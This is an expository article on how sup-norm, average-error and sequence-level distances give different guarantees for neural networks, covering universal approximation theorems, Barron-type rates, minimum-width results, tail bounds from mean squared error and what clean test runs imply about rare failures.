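# Sup-norm, average-error and sequence-level guarantees for learned models, and what each implies off-distribution

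## How closeness between a model and its target is measured

In machine learning theory, a guarantee is a theorem stating that a learned model's outputs are close to the outputs it should give, under a particular measure of closeness. The sup norm is the largest error over a stated set of inputs. Average-error norms, chiefly the L2 norm, weight each error by how often its input occurs. Sequence-level distances, such as the KL divergence, compare the probabilities that a model and its target give to whole strings of words or actions. A model can be almost perfect by one measure and as bad as possible by another because of inputs that the training data seldom or never contain. Anyone relying on a model in unfamiliar conditions therefore has to check which measure a guarantee uses before considering the size of its bound.

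### The target and the data

The target function, f, is the function that the learned model, g, should match. When labels are noisy, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) takes f to be the conditional mean, which is the average label at each input, because no other predictor has a lower expected squared error. The expected squared error of g is then the noise in the labels, which no model can remove, plus the average squared gap between f and g. Training on squared loss reduces that average gap. For a model that acts or writes, the target is a policy, which gives a distribution over actions or tokens (word fragments) for each history.

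All of these measures assume a fixed target function f. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) disputes this assumption for intelligent behaviour, arguing that complex systems may supply no stable mapping from inputs to outputs for a network to approximate. This objection applies whichever norm is used, and the theorems cannot be used to answer it because they take the existence of f as given.

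The data distribution, P, is the probability law that produces the inputs. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, state the usual assumption that the training examples and all later inputs are independent draws from P. The support of P is roughly the region where P puts its probability. A point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability. For photographs or text, nobody can write down P or say exactly where its support ends.

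### Largest error and average error

The sup norm of the error over a set K is

sup over x in K of |f(x) − g(x)|.

Probability plays no part in it. The set K does, and a sup-norm bound without its K has no content.

The L^p(P) error is

( E |f(x) − g(x)|^p )^(1/p), with x drawn from P.

The L^p error is the mean absolute error when p = 1 and the root mean squared error when p = 2. Larger values of p give large errors more weight.

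Suppose g equals f everywhere except on a region A, where it is off by 1, and suppose P gives A a probability of one in a million. The mean squared error is 1² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶. The L2(P) error is the square root of that, 10⁻³. The sup error over the support is 1. If users send a billion queries drawn from P, about 1,000 of them fail. For general p the error is 10^(−6/p), which comes to 0.1 at p = 6 and about 0.5 at p = 20, and it approaches 1 as p grows. The model is the same throughout. (The figures 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ also describe one and the same average, so it pays to check whether a paper reports the squared error or its root.)

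The L^p(P) errors never decrease as p increases, and none exceeds the sup error over the support, so a small sup error makes every average small. Small averages do not bound the sup error, however. If the error is 1 on a set A and 0 elsewhere, the averages go to zero as P(A) approaches zero, while the sup error stays at 1.

Most networks compute continuous functions, so if f is continuous too, the error in the example can't jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of A and must rise across a strip around it. The strip can be arbitrarily thin, so the example's figures barely change unless something limits how steeply f and g can vary. For classifiers, the definition of the L∞ norm matters more. Many papers define it as an essential supremum, which ignores sets of probability or volume zero. For continuous f and g, the essential supremum under P equals the largest error over the support. The two can differ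 when the target jumps from one class to another, and an attacker can pick a single point that the essential supremum ignores.

Trained networks can also have a maximum error far larger than their average error. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, fitted a feed-forward network to the function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x) using 1,000 uniformly distributed samples. The L1 error was 0.0028 and the largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much, even though the input was one-dimensional and the samples densely covered the interval.

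### Distances between distributions over sequences

A policy gives probabilities, so its closeness to a target is measured by a distance between distributions. To adapt the example, suppose the inputs are prompts, the target has one fixed response to each prompt in A, and the model gives that response a probability of only 0.001. The two agree on all other prompts. Let p be the joint probability of a prompt and response under the target, and q the joint probability under the model.

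| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Hellinger distance | square root of (1 − the sum of √(pq) over all sequences) | about 10⁻³ |
| KL divergence | expected value of log(p/q) under the target's distribution | about 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Density ratio | p/q for a given sequence | 1,000 at its largest |
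| Coverage profile at N | probability, under the target's distribution, that p/q is at least N | 10⁻⁶ for N from 2 to 1,000 |

Total variation behaves like the L1 error and Hellinger distance like the L2 error. Only the largest density ratio resembles the sup norm. The KL divergence is infinite when the model assigns zero probability to an event that has positive probability under the target. But if the model's probability for a rare event is 1,000 times too small, the logarithm turns that factor into about 7, which is then multiplied by the event's small probability under the target, so the error adds almost nothing to the divergence.

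### Rare, shifted and adversarial inputs

A rare input is a draw from P that has very low probability but lies inside the support. In the example, it is a prompt or picture that falls in A, and the average error still includes it, with a weight of one in a million.

Shifted inputs are drawn from another distribution, Q, which may or may not stay within the support of P. Suppose Q stays within the support but gives A a probability of one tenth. The same model's mean squared error then rises from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, its L2(Q) error is about 0.32, and about 100 million of a billion queries fail. If Q instead puts probability outside the support of P, no L^p(P) bound constrains the model there, because redefining g outside the support leaves every L^p(P) error unchanged.

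An adversarial input is chosen to make the model fail. Petersen and Zech describe the familiar case from image classification, an input that differs from a correctly classified picture by less than the eye can detect. Because an attacker chooses the input, its probability under P has no bearing on how often it occurs, and an attacker who can reach A can make the model fail every time. It is often hard to tell whether such inputs lie inside the support, since a faintly altered photograph may be a very unlikely photograph or a pattern that no camera would ever produce. A sup-norm bound over K limits the error on every input in K, whether or not the input lies in the support, but gives no guarantee outside K.

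Berner and colleagues say that accuracy on average is not enough under distribution shift or in security-critical uses, such as face recognition for identity checks. They propose requiring accuracy at every point of the input cube. This covers a shift or an attack within the cube, though it may be a far stronger requirement than either case needs.

### Existing, being found, being in hand

A guarantee specifies both how closeness is measured and what it is a guarantee about. People tend to confuse three different claims about the latter.

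An approximation guarantee states that there is a network within a given distance of the target function f. The best-known examples are the universal approximation theorems. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that, in their basic form, these theorems don't give the number of neurons required or a way to find the weights.

A learning guarantee bounds the error of a procedure that takes the values of f at m points, perhaps with noise, and returns a function. The bound holds for every f in a stated class. Even if for every n some network with n nonzero weights comes within n^(−α) of f, n samples may not be enough to learn f to that accuracy. They are enough for approximation by polynomials, as one would expect from counting equations and unknowns, but this count fails for the functions that neural networks approximate well. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025),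 in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, show that the accuracy any procedure can reach may improve much more slowly with the number of samples than the accuracy of the best network improves with its size. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, go further and prove that networks can exist as approximate minimisers of standard training objectives even though no randomised algorithm can compute them with probability better than 1/2. Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, found in experiments that trained networks did relatively poorly on functions for which strong approximation theorems are available.

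Theorists usually split the distance between the two claims into parts. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bounds a trained network's excess loss, meaning its expected loss minus the lowest possible, by a sum of three terms. Approximation error is the excess loss of the best network in the class. Statistical error comes from using a finite sample in place of P. Optimisation error arises when the training algorithm stops short of the best fit to that sample. Each term is a difference in average loss, so controlling all three gives only an average-error guarantee.

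A learning guarantee typically holds with high probability or in expectation over training samples, and only if its assumptions hold, so it is weak evidence about any particular trained network. The usual direct evidence is a test on fresh draws from P, which estimates an average and can miss rare failures. The network in the example has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100,000 draws without a failure, and about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million. A sup-norm claim about a single network requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers every input in the stated set.

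### Two meanings of "uniform"

"Uniform convergence" invites a further confusion. In mathematical analysis it means that a sequence of functions approaches a limit in the sup norm, and this is the sense in statements of the universal approximation theorem. In learning theory it means that training loss and expected loss are close for all functions in a class at once. Jiao and colleagues write the quantity as

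sup over φ in the class of |L(φ) − L̂(φ)|,

where L is the expected loss and L̂ the average loss on the sample. The supremum runs over functions. Inside it, both losses are averages over inputs.

Under squared error, the network that fails on A has an expected loss of 10⁻⁶, and its training loss on 100,000 examples is most likely zero. The gap between the two losses is then 10⁻⁶, which would satisfy any practical uniform convergence bound, but the network's largest error is still 1.

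A network can have a small average error even when uniform convergence gives no useful bound on that error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, built examples in which gradient descent, the standard training method, finds classifiers with test error below a small ε. Even when they applied uniform convergence only to the classifiers that gradient descent outputs, the resulting error bound was larger than 1 − ε, which is too large to be useful.

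### What "networks can approximate any function" leaves out

Zhao remarks that the choice of norm changes what approximation means, and that a good L2 approximation may behave poorly in regions of negligible probability. Popular summaries of the theory tend to omit the norm. *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (Ismailov, 2024) gives the classical theorem in full. If f is any continuous function on a compact (closed and bounded) set K, and the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each neuron) is suitable, then for any tolerance ε, some network with one hidden layer differs from f by less than ε at every point of K.

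The approximation guarantee can fail if the domain is unbounded or not closed. On the interval from −10 to 10, a network with the ReLU activation, max(0, x), can approximate x² to within any chosen error. But its graph consists of finitely many straight pieces, so far enough outside the interval the gap to x² grows without limit. On the open interval from 0 to 1, the function 1/x is continuous but unbounded, and no network with a continuous activation stays within any finite distance of it.

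*Known Operator Learning and Hybrid Machine Learning in Medical Imaging* (2021), a review article, summarizes the universal approximation theorem as the claim that a single-layer network can "learn" any continuous function on a compact set, which it describes as "a representative sample of the data at hand". The theorem establishes only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. The description of the compact set is a more serious error because it replaces a whole region with a collection of data points, and closeness at finitely many points doesn't imply closeness between them. A few lines later, the article also drops the requirement that the function be continuous.

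An abstract can also omit the measure and the exponent. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) states in its abstract that transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, can universally approximate continuous sequence-to-sequence functions on a compact domain, but it names no norm. The theorems use an L^p distance with p finite, integrated over the volume of the input space. This differs from both the sup norm and an average under the data distribution P. At p = 2 and a tolerance of 10⁻³, the bound allows a network that is off by 1 on a region with a volume of one millionth and exact elsewhere. Real data can be concentrated in a small volume, and if P puts half its probability in that region, the network has a mean squared error of 0.5 on the data.

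## Universal approximation theorems and the norm each one uses

The classical universal approximation theorems concern networks with one hidden layer, which compute sums of the form

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_N σ(w_N·x + b_N),

where σ is the activation function and N is the number of neurons. Each theorem states that for any tolerance, some N and some choice of weights bring G that close to the target. The theorems differ in the activations they allow, the inputs they cover and the norm.

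Cybenko's *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1989) covers the unit cube and sigmoidal activations, which tend to 0 at −∞ and 1 at +∞. In Hornik's *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (1991), the norm depends on the application. The sup norm is appropriate when the network must perform well on all inputs in a set at once, and L^p(μ) when the inputs are random and average performance matters. The measure μ plays the part of the data distribution P. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, by Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), establishes which activations work.

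| Source | Activation | Targets and domain | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybenko | continuous, sigmoidal | continuous functions on the unit cube | sup |
| Cybenko | bounded, measurable, sigmoidal | integrable functions on the unit cube | L1, by volume |
| Hornik | continuous, bounded, not constant | continuous functions on any compact set | sup |
| Hornik | bounded, not constant | L^p(μ) functions on the whole space, for any finite μ | L^p(μ), p finite |
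| Leshno and colleagues | locally bounded, piecewise continuous, not a polynomial | continuous functions on any compact set | sup |
| Leshno and colleagues | the same | L^p(μ) functions, for μ with a density and compact support | L^p(μ), p finite |

The condition in the last two rows is necessary as well as sufficient. If σ is a polynomial of degree k, every sum of neurons is a polynomial of degree at most k, however many neurons it has. ReLU satisfies the condition, but Hornik's theorems exclude it because it is unbounded. The bias b matters too. With σ = sin and no biases, every network is an odd function, so none can approximate the cosine on the interval from −1 to 1.

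Leshno and colleagues give a short proof for a smooth activation σ and a single input. The difference quotient [σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)]/h is a network with two neurons. As h shrinks, it approaches the derivative with respect to w, which is xσ′(wx + b). Repeating the step k times gives x^k σ^(k)(wx + b), and setting w = 0 leaves x^k times a constant. Because σ is not a polynomial, some b makes that constant nonzero. Networks can therefore approximate every power of x, and so every polynomial. By Weierstrass's theorem, they can then approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval. The output weights in this construction are of order 1/h, so they grow without limit as the approximation improves. Cybenko also notes that the theorem does not limit the number of neurons or the size of the weights.

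### Targets that jump

The sup-norm theorems require a continuous target, whereas the L^p theorems also cover targets that jump. Hornik gives the standard example, a function that is 0 between −1 and 0 and 1 between 0 and 1. A continuous network's output at the jump must differ from at least one of these two values by 1/2 or more, so its sup error is at least 1/2. The average error can be made arbitrarily small by using a steep enough ramp from 0 to 1. A ramp of width 10⁻⁶ has a root mean squared error of about 2 × 10⁻⁴.

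Any classifier with sharp boundaries is a target of this kind. Cybenko proved that for any division of the cube into finitely many classes, some network comes within ε of the correct label everywhere except on a set of volume at most ε. The theorem limits the volume of the misclassified points but, in Cybenko's words, "does not guarantee their location". For a single closed region D, Cybenko also constructed a network that correctly classifies every point of D and every point at least ε away from D. This result is more useful because it confines the mistakes to a thin shell around D, so a user would know which inputs to distrust.

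Hornik's L^p theorem has a similar consequence for any measurable target. For every ε > 0, there are a compact set X and a network such that the error is below ε at every point of X and the rest of the space has μ-measure below ε. The user doesn't get to choose X, which comes from the proof, so it may not contain the inputs the user cares about.

### Beyond the compact set

ReLU networks can fail outside a compact set on bounded targets as well as on unbounded ones such as x². In one variable, the network's outermost pieces are straight lines, so its largest distance from sin(x) over the whole real line is at least 1, no better than the constant 0. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (van Nuland, 2024) points out that the classical theorems, in both norms, allow errors that grow exponentially or faster with the size of the input.

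The average error can be small despite such growth, even when the support is the whole line. Suppose the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the error at x is 10⁻⁶ × e^|x|. The L2 error is then about 4 × 10⁻⁶, but the error is about 485 at x = 20, a point in the support that no data set will ever contain.

Van Nuland proved that networks with one hidden layer can approximate, in the sup norm over the whole space, every continuous function that fades to zero far from the origin. The activation must be continuous, not a polynomial, and close to polynomials for large positive and large negative inputs. This result is not obvious, because a single neuron's output varies in only one direction. With two or more inputs, no nonzero network with one hidden layer fades to zero itself, so the approximating networks only come close to doing so.

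For bounded activations with different limits on the left and right, such as sigmoids, van Nuland also determined exactly which functions networks can approximate. With two hidden layers, these are the limits of sums of products of the form tanh(a₁·x) × … × tanh(a_m·x), and further layers add nothing. With two or more inputs, networks with one hidden layer can approximate fewer functions. For any distance d, there is a network with two hidden layers such that every network with one differs from it by at least d at some input. Such networks can be built from a smoothed version of the logical AND. On a compact set, one hidden layer is enough to approximate every continuous function, so this difference between architectures appears only at large inputs, where the training data usually give no guidance.

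### How many neurons each norm costs

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, bounded the number of neurons, which the classical theorems leave open, for functions whose Fourier transform is small at high frequencies. Let C_f be the integral of the frequency's magnitude times the size of the transform. If C_f is finite, then for every probability measure μ on a ball of radius r and every n, some network with n sigmoidal neurons satisfies

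∫ (f − f_n)² dμ ≤ (2rC_f)²/n.

With r = 1 and C_f = 5, the L2(μ) error is at most 10/√n, which is 0.1 for 10,000 neurons and 0.01 for a million. The exponent of n does not depend on the number of inputs. By comparison, a grid with ten points along each of 20 axes has 10²⁰ points. The bound can still depend on the number of inputs through C_f, which grows quickly as inputs are added for some families of functions.

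The bound comes from random sampling. The Fourier representation expresses f as an average over infinitely many neurons. Averaging n of them drawn at random gives an expected squared error at any fixed x of a constant divided by n, as for any sample mean. Averaging over x under μ then shows that at least one draw has a mean squared error this small. Barron's theorem therefore holds for every distribution μ on the ball, but the draw that works may depend on μ, so the theorem does not guarantee one network that is good under all of them.

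A sup-norm bound needs a single draw that works at every x simultaneously, and for these functions the extra cost turns out to be small. Liao, Ming and Yu (2025), in *Sharp uniform approximation for spectral Barron functions by deep neural networks*, set the rates side by side. They measure smoothness by an index s, the power of the frequency in the integral, so Barron's condition is s = 1. Barron had already obtained the N^(−1/2) rate in the sup norm for s = 1 with step-function neurons, at the price of a factor √d, where d is the number of inputs. Liao and colleagues needed only s = 1/2. For ReLU networks with L hidden layers of N neurons each, and sL at most 1/2, they found

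- an L^p error of order √p × N^(−sL), for finite p;
- a sup error of order √(dL) × N^(−sL) × √(ln N).

The factor √p comes from a classical inequality on random signs. It grows without limit as p does, so letting p go to infinity doesn't turn the L^p bound into a sup-norm bound. If p is about ln N, however, √p is about √(ln N), which is the logarithmic factor in the second bound and is about 3 at N = 10,000. The abstract describes the constants as independent of the dimension, but the sup-norm bound contains √d, which is 100 for an input with 10,000 coordinates. Liao and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order N^(−sL), so the upper and lower rates differ by at most the logarithmic factor.

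On a bounded domain, going from a sup-norm bound to an L^p bound is easier than the reverse, because a small sup error makes every L^p error small. *Approximation Rates of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) uses this to extend the optimal sup-norm rate for shallow networks with powers of ReLU as activations to L^p for every finite p.

Uniform accuracy therefore does not require especially many neurons, at least for Barron's class of functions. It can require far more training samples, and the learning guarantees for the same class bound only average error. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (2026) derives a learning rate from an approximation rate. A deep ReLU network with S nonzero parameters reaches an error of order S^(−1/2 − s/d), up to logarithmic factors. Squaring this gives S^(−1 − 2s/d), while fitting S parameters to n noisy samples adds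 a statistical error of about S/n. The two balance when S is about n^(d/(2d + 2s)), which gives a mean squared error of order n^(−(d + 2s)/(2d + 2s)) but no bound on the error at the worst input. For large d the exponent is close to −1/2.

### A width that suffices on average and fails uniformly

When a deep network's width (the number of neurons in its widest hidden layer) is fixed and its depth can grow, the minimum width for universal approximation can depend on the norm. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* that ReLU networks of width w, with d_x inputs and d_y outputs, can approximate every L^p function on the whole space, in the L^p norm by volume, if and only if w is at least max(d_x + 1, d_y). For one input and two outputs, the minimum width is therefore 2. They also proved that the minimum is 3 for uniform approximation of continuous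 functions from [0, 1] to the plane.

Their narrow networks round each input coordinate to K binary digits and join the digits into one number, so that 0.101 and 0.011 become 0.101011. They then map this codeword to another number, which encodes the desired output, and unpack that number into d_y coordinates. Because everything passes through a single number, the networks do not need to carry all their inputs and all their outputs side by side.

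Rounding is a step function and a ReLU network is continuous, so the network can round correctly except in thin strips around the jumps. Within a strip, the codeword changes continuously from one value to the next. The intermediate values may be codes for unrelated outputs, so the network can produce almost anything in its output range there. The strips can be made arbitrarily thin, which is enough for approximation in the L^p norm.

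The position of the strips matters more than their volume. With one input and K = 10, there are 1,023 jumps, spaced about 0.001 apart. If each strip is 10⁻⁹ wide, the strips together fill about a millionth of the interval, so a random input almost never falls into one. But every input is within about 0.001 of a strip, so an attacker who can move an input that far can always reach one.

A different construction of the same width might have avoided the strips, so Park and colleagues needed a target that no network of width 2 can approximate uniformly. They used a curve in the plane. The first part winds around the origin and ends there. A short middle part leads to (−1, 0), and the last part runs from there to (1, 0), enclosing the first part without touching it.

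After a change of coordinates, each ReLU layer in a network of width 2 leaves a wedge-shaped region of the plane as it is and pushes everything outside the wedge onto its boundary. Suppose such a network stays within 1/100 of the curve, and take the last layer that alters a small box around the origin. Just after that layer, the whole image lies on one side of some line through the box. The finished curve winds around the box, so later layers must still move parts of the first stretch that lie outside the box. The last stretch and the box enclose those parts. A ReLU step either leaves an enclosed point in place or moves it onto the image of whatever encloses it. If the point lands on the last stretch, two inputs with well-separated targets receive the same output from then on, and the error at one of them exceeds 1/100. If it lands on the box, a later layer has altered the box, which contradicts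 the choice of layer. So no network of width 2 stays within 1/100 of the curve, whatever its depth.

Width max(d_x + 1, d_y) is enough for uniform approximation on a compact set if the network has step neurons as well as ReLU neurons, because step neurons let it round exactly.

Kim, Min and Park (2023), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation Using ReLU Networks on Compact Domain*, showed that the minimum width also depends on the domain. On the unit cube, it falls to max(d_x, d_y, 2) for L^p approximation. Uniform approximation needs a width of at least d_y + 1 when d_x < d_y ≤ 2d_x. This lower bound holds for ReLU and many other activations, so the gap between the two norms is not limited to the example of one curve in the plane. The bounds they prove and collect give the following minimum widths for ReLU.

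| Inputs, outputs | L^p on the unit cube | L^p on the whole space | Sup norm on the unit cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10, 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 10, 10 | 10 | 11 | between 11 and 20 |
| 10, 20 | 20 | 20 | between 21 and 30 |

For leaky ReLU, a variant with a small slope on negative inputs, an upper bound that Kim and colleagues cite shows that the value in the last case is exactly 21.

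The result matters because it shows that a class of networks that can make the average error arbitrarily small may be unable to do the same for the largest error, even for a smooth-looking target on a closed interval. The difference of one neuron per layer is negligible in practice, and no engineer would choose a network this narrow.

The pattern reverses for depth, as Park and colleagues note. One hidden layer is enough for uniform approximation on a compact set but not for L^p approximation, measured by volume, on the whole space, so the norms can be ranked only when the domain is the same. The L^p approximation fails again because each neuron is constant in all directions but one, which gives any nonzero one-layer network with several inputs an infinite L^p norm.

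### Transformers and other sequence models

The transformer theorem of Yun and colleagues uses an L^p distance for the same reason as the narrow-network results. Its proof first replaces the target with a piecewise constant function, which a continuous network can match only outside a set of small volume around the jumps. Kim and colleagues obtained L^p results of the same type for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. The minimum widths are the same as on the unit cube.

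An L^p bound that weights errors by volume does not limit the error on any text prompt. A prompt enters a transformer as a list of vectors, each taken from a finite vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts, and a finite set of points has zero volume. The bound is more informative for images or sensor readings, whose values vary almost continuously.

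In principle, a large enough network can approximate any function in the sup norm over a finite set of prompts, because it can store a separate answer for each one. Park and colleagues use a small case of this in their proof, where a ReLU network of width 2 takes any prescribed values at finitely many points on a line. There are too many prompts to build a network this way in practice. The theorem of Yun and colleagues also fixes the sequence length in advance, so a prompt with one more token lies outside its domain, just as a point outside K does in the classical theorems.

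### One network for a family of distributions

Between an average under P and accuracy at every point lies a requirement on a family 𝒬 of distributions. It asks for a single network g with

sup over Q in 𝒬 of ( E_Q |f(x) − g(x)|^p )^(1/p) ≤ ε.

This is the L^p(P) error if 𝒬 contains only P, and the sup error over K if 𝒬 contains every distribution on K, including point masses. Barron's theorem as stated does not meet the requirement, because the network it guarantees may differ between distributions.

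The classical theorems do yield a version of it, even when the distributions extend beyond every compact set. Suppose f is continuous, its values lie between −B and B, and every Q in the family gives the outside of some compact set K a probability of at most δ. A sup-norm theorem provides a network within ε of f on K. One more ReLU layer can clip its output to the range from −B to B, which does no harm on K and limits the error elsewhere to 2B. For every Q in the family, the mean squared error is then at most

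ε² + 4B²δ.

With B = 1, ε = 10⁻³ and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 5 × 10⁻⁶, and its square root is about 0.002. The bound holds for the same network under every distribution in the family, including those concentrated on very different parts of K. Outside K, the clipped network's error may still be as large as its range allows. A distribution that puts a tenth of its probability there is not in the family, and the mean squared error under it can reach 0.4. The guarantee therefore covers shifts within a family specified in advance.

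### Does universality make networks unsafe?

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, argues from universal approximation that every useful network must have catastrophic failures throughout its input space, so perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. A catastrophe here is a place where a tiny change of input causes a dramatic change of output. Yao claims that almost every smooth function is dense with singularities, and that adversarial examples show that real tasks are functions of this kind. According to Yao, a universal approximator can approximate such functions and must do so to be useful, which makes every useful one unsafe.

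The last step confuses a class of functions with its members. Universality means that the class contains a network near each continuous target, the calm ones included. Polynomials are universal on an interval too, and this does not make the polynomial x unstable. The sup-norm theorems in fact point the other way. If g is within ε of f at every point of K, then for any two points x and x′ of K,

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + 2ε.

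A target that changes little under small perturbations therefore has networks near it that also change little.

The premises are also weak. Yao invokes Whitney's theorem on singularities, which describes the folds and cusps of typical smooth maps. These form only thin sets, and the output does not jump at a fold. The function x², for example, has a fold at 0, where its slope is zero. Adversarial examples do not show that the task itself is unstable either. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the correct label stays the same. Only the network's answer changes, which reveals a gap between the network and its target.

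Yao classifies the boundaries between a ReLU network's linear pieces as catastrophic. The slope changes at these boundaries, but the output does not jump. For example, a network could have a million neurons of the form max(0, x − k/1,000,000), for k from 0 to 999,999, each with an output weight of 10⁻⁹. Every point between 0 and 1 would then lie within a millionth of a boundary, but the slope would never exceed 0.001, so the output would change by at most 0.001 over the whole interval.

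Yao's numbers are also inconsistent. For 100 neurons with two inputs and a perturbation of 0.01, one formula gives a catastrophe density of about 0.43, while the asymptotic formula gives a density indistinguishable from 1. Yao then uses the asymptotic formula to calculate that the largest safe network has 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ neurons or parameters, so even a single neuron would be unsafe. But one ReLU neuron with two inputs has one straight crease, and the points within 0.001 of it fill at most about 0.13 per cent of a disc of radius 1.

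The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly a model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters, not its inputs. Yao also cites the enormous ratios between the matrix's largest and smallest eigenvalues as proof of instability, but when a model is in use, its parameters stay fixed and its inputs vary.

Yao responds to the objection that networks work well in practice by arguing that data occupy a small part of the input space, so random inputs seldom trigger a failure but adversarial or unfamiliar inputs can easily do so. This fairly describes a network with a small average error and a large sup error. Many trained networks may fit that description, but the universal approximation theorems do not imply that all of them must. The theorems also do not support Yao's corollary that no universal approximator can provide guarantees about another, because checking one network with fixed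 weights does not require the ability to approximate arbitrary functions. In the million-neuron example, adding up the output weights is enough to prove the bound of 0.001.

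## Average error and what it says about rare inputs

Statistical learning theory, unlike the approximation theorems, deals with the network that training produces. Its standard result bounds that network's expected loss under the data distribution P, and the number of samples required grows polynomially with the network's size.

A simple version takes only a few lines. If a network has W weights and each is a 32-bit number, there are at most 2^(32W) possible networks. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and consider one network chosen without reference to the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its average loss on m independent samples differs from its expected loss by more than η is at most 2e^(−2mη²). Multiplying by the number of networks bounds the chance that any of them has so large a gap. This chance is at most δ if

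m ≥ (22.2W + ln(2/δ)) / (2η²),

where 22.2 is 32 × ln 2. Whichever network training then picks, its expected loss is at most its training loss plus η.

For a million weights and η = 0.01, m is about 110 billion. If the network makes no mistakes on the training data, m falls to about 2.2 billion. A network with a failure probability above η gets all m examples right with probability at most e^(−ηm), so η replaces 2η² in the formula. Sharper versions use the number of ways a class of networks can label a sample, and for ReLU classifiers the required m then grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers.

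Real networks often do well with far fewer samples than such bounds require, and Nagarajan and Kolter's examples suggest that the bounds may be too loose to explain why. Testing on fresh data avoids this problem because the network is already fixed, so the calculation only has to cover that one network. About 18,400 test examples are enough to estimate its expected loss to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, regardless of the network's size.

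Both routes limit the average error. The number of training examples needed is moderate for a failure rate of 1 per cent, but it grows as the tolerated rate shrinks. For a rate of one in a billion, the million-weight network would have to make no mistakes on about 2 × 10¹⁶ training examples.

### From the average to the tail

Let ε be the L2(P) error, so that ε² is the mean squared error. Inputs where the error is at least t contribute at least t² × P(error ≥ t) to that mean. The other inputs can't contribute less than zero, so

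P(error ≥ t) ≤ ε²/t².

With ε = 10⁻³, the bound gives the following limits.

| Size of error, t | Largest possible probability | Expected number in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | up to 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | up to 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻² | up to 10 million |
| 0.001 | 1 | no limit |

The bound ε²/t² is the best that follows from ε alone, because a network that is off by exactly t on a region of probability ε²/t², and exact elsewhere, attains it. The one-in-a-million example does so at t = 1. To expect at most one error of size 1 in a billion queries, a user needs ε to be about 3 × 10⁻⁵ or less, which is a mean squared error of 10⁻⁹. For the spectral Barron functions of the previous section, the guaranteed mean squared error after n samples falls roughly as 1/√n when the functions have many inputs, so reaching 10⁻⁹ takes about 10¹⁸ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

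Bounding the L^p error for a larger p gives a tail bound that falls faster as t grows, since the same argument yields P(error ≥ t) ≤ (L^p error / t)^p. An L4 error of 10⁻³ would limit the probability of an error of size 1 or more to 10⁻¹². But an L2 guarantee does not ensure an L4 error that small. In the one-in-a-million example, the L4 error is about 0.03, so the tail bound is again 10⁻⁶.

The average also limits the mean squared error within any group of inputs to at most ε²/π, where π is the group's probability. With ε = 10⁻³, a type of query that makes up 1 per cent of traffic has a root mean squared error of at most 0.01. For a type that makes up one query in a million, the limit is 1, which adds no information if errors cannot exceed 1.

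On a finite set of inputs, this argument also bounds the error at single inputs: an input with probability π has error at most ε/√π. This bound is useless for prompts. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so under a uniform distribution ε would have to be below 10⁻²³⁵ to rule out an error of size 1 on every prompt.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each independent draw from P. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

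(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A model with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean result.

After 100,000 passes the limit is 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 30,000 failures in a billion queries. The one-in-a-million network would probably pass all of these tests, and the limit would then be thirty times its true failure rate. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes three billion passes. One failure in n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

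The rule depends on conditions that real test sets often don't meet. A thousand prompts written from 50 templates may give little more information than 50 independent tests if the template decides whether the model fails, and the limit is then about 6 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. The tests must also be new, so a developer who trains on the failures and runs the same tests again can't apply the rule to the second result. The grader must also recognise failures, because one that catches only half of them doubles the limit to 6/n.

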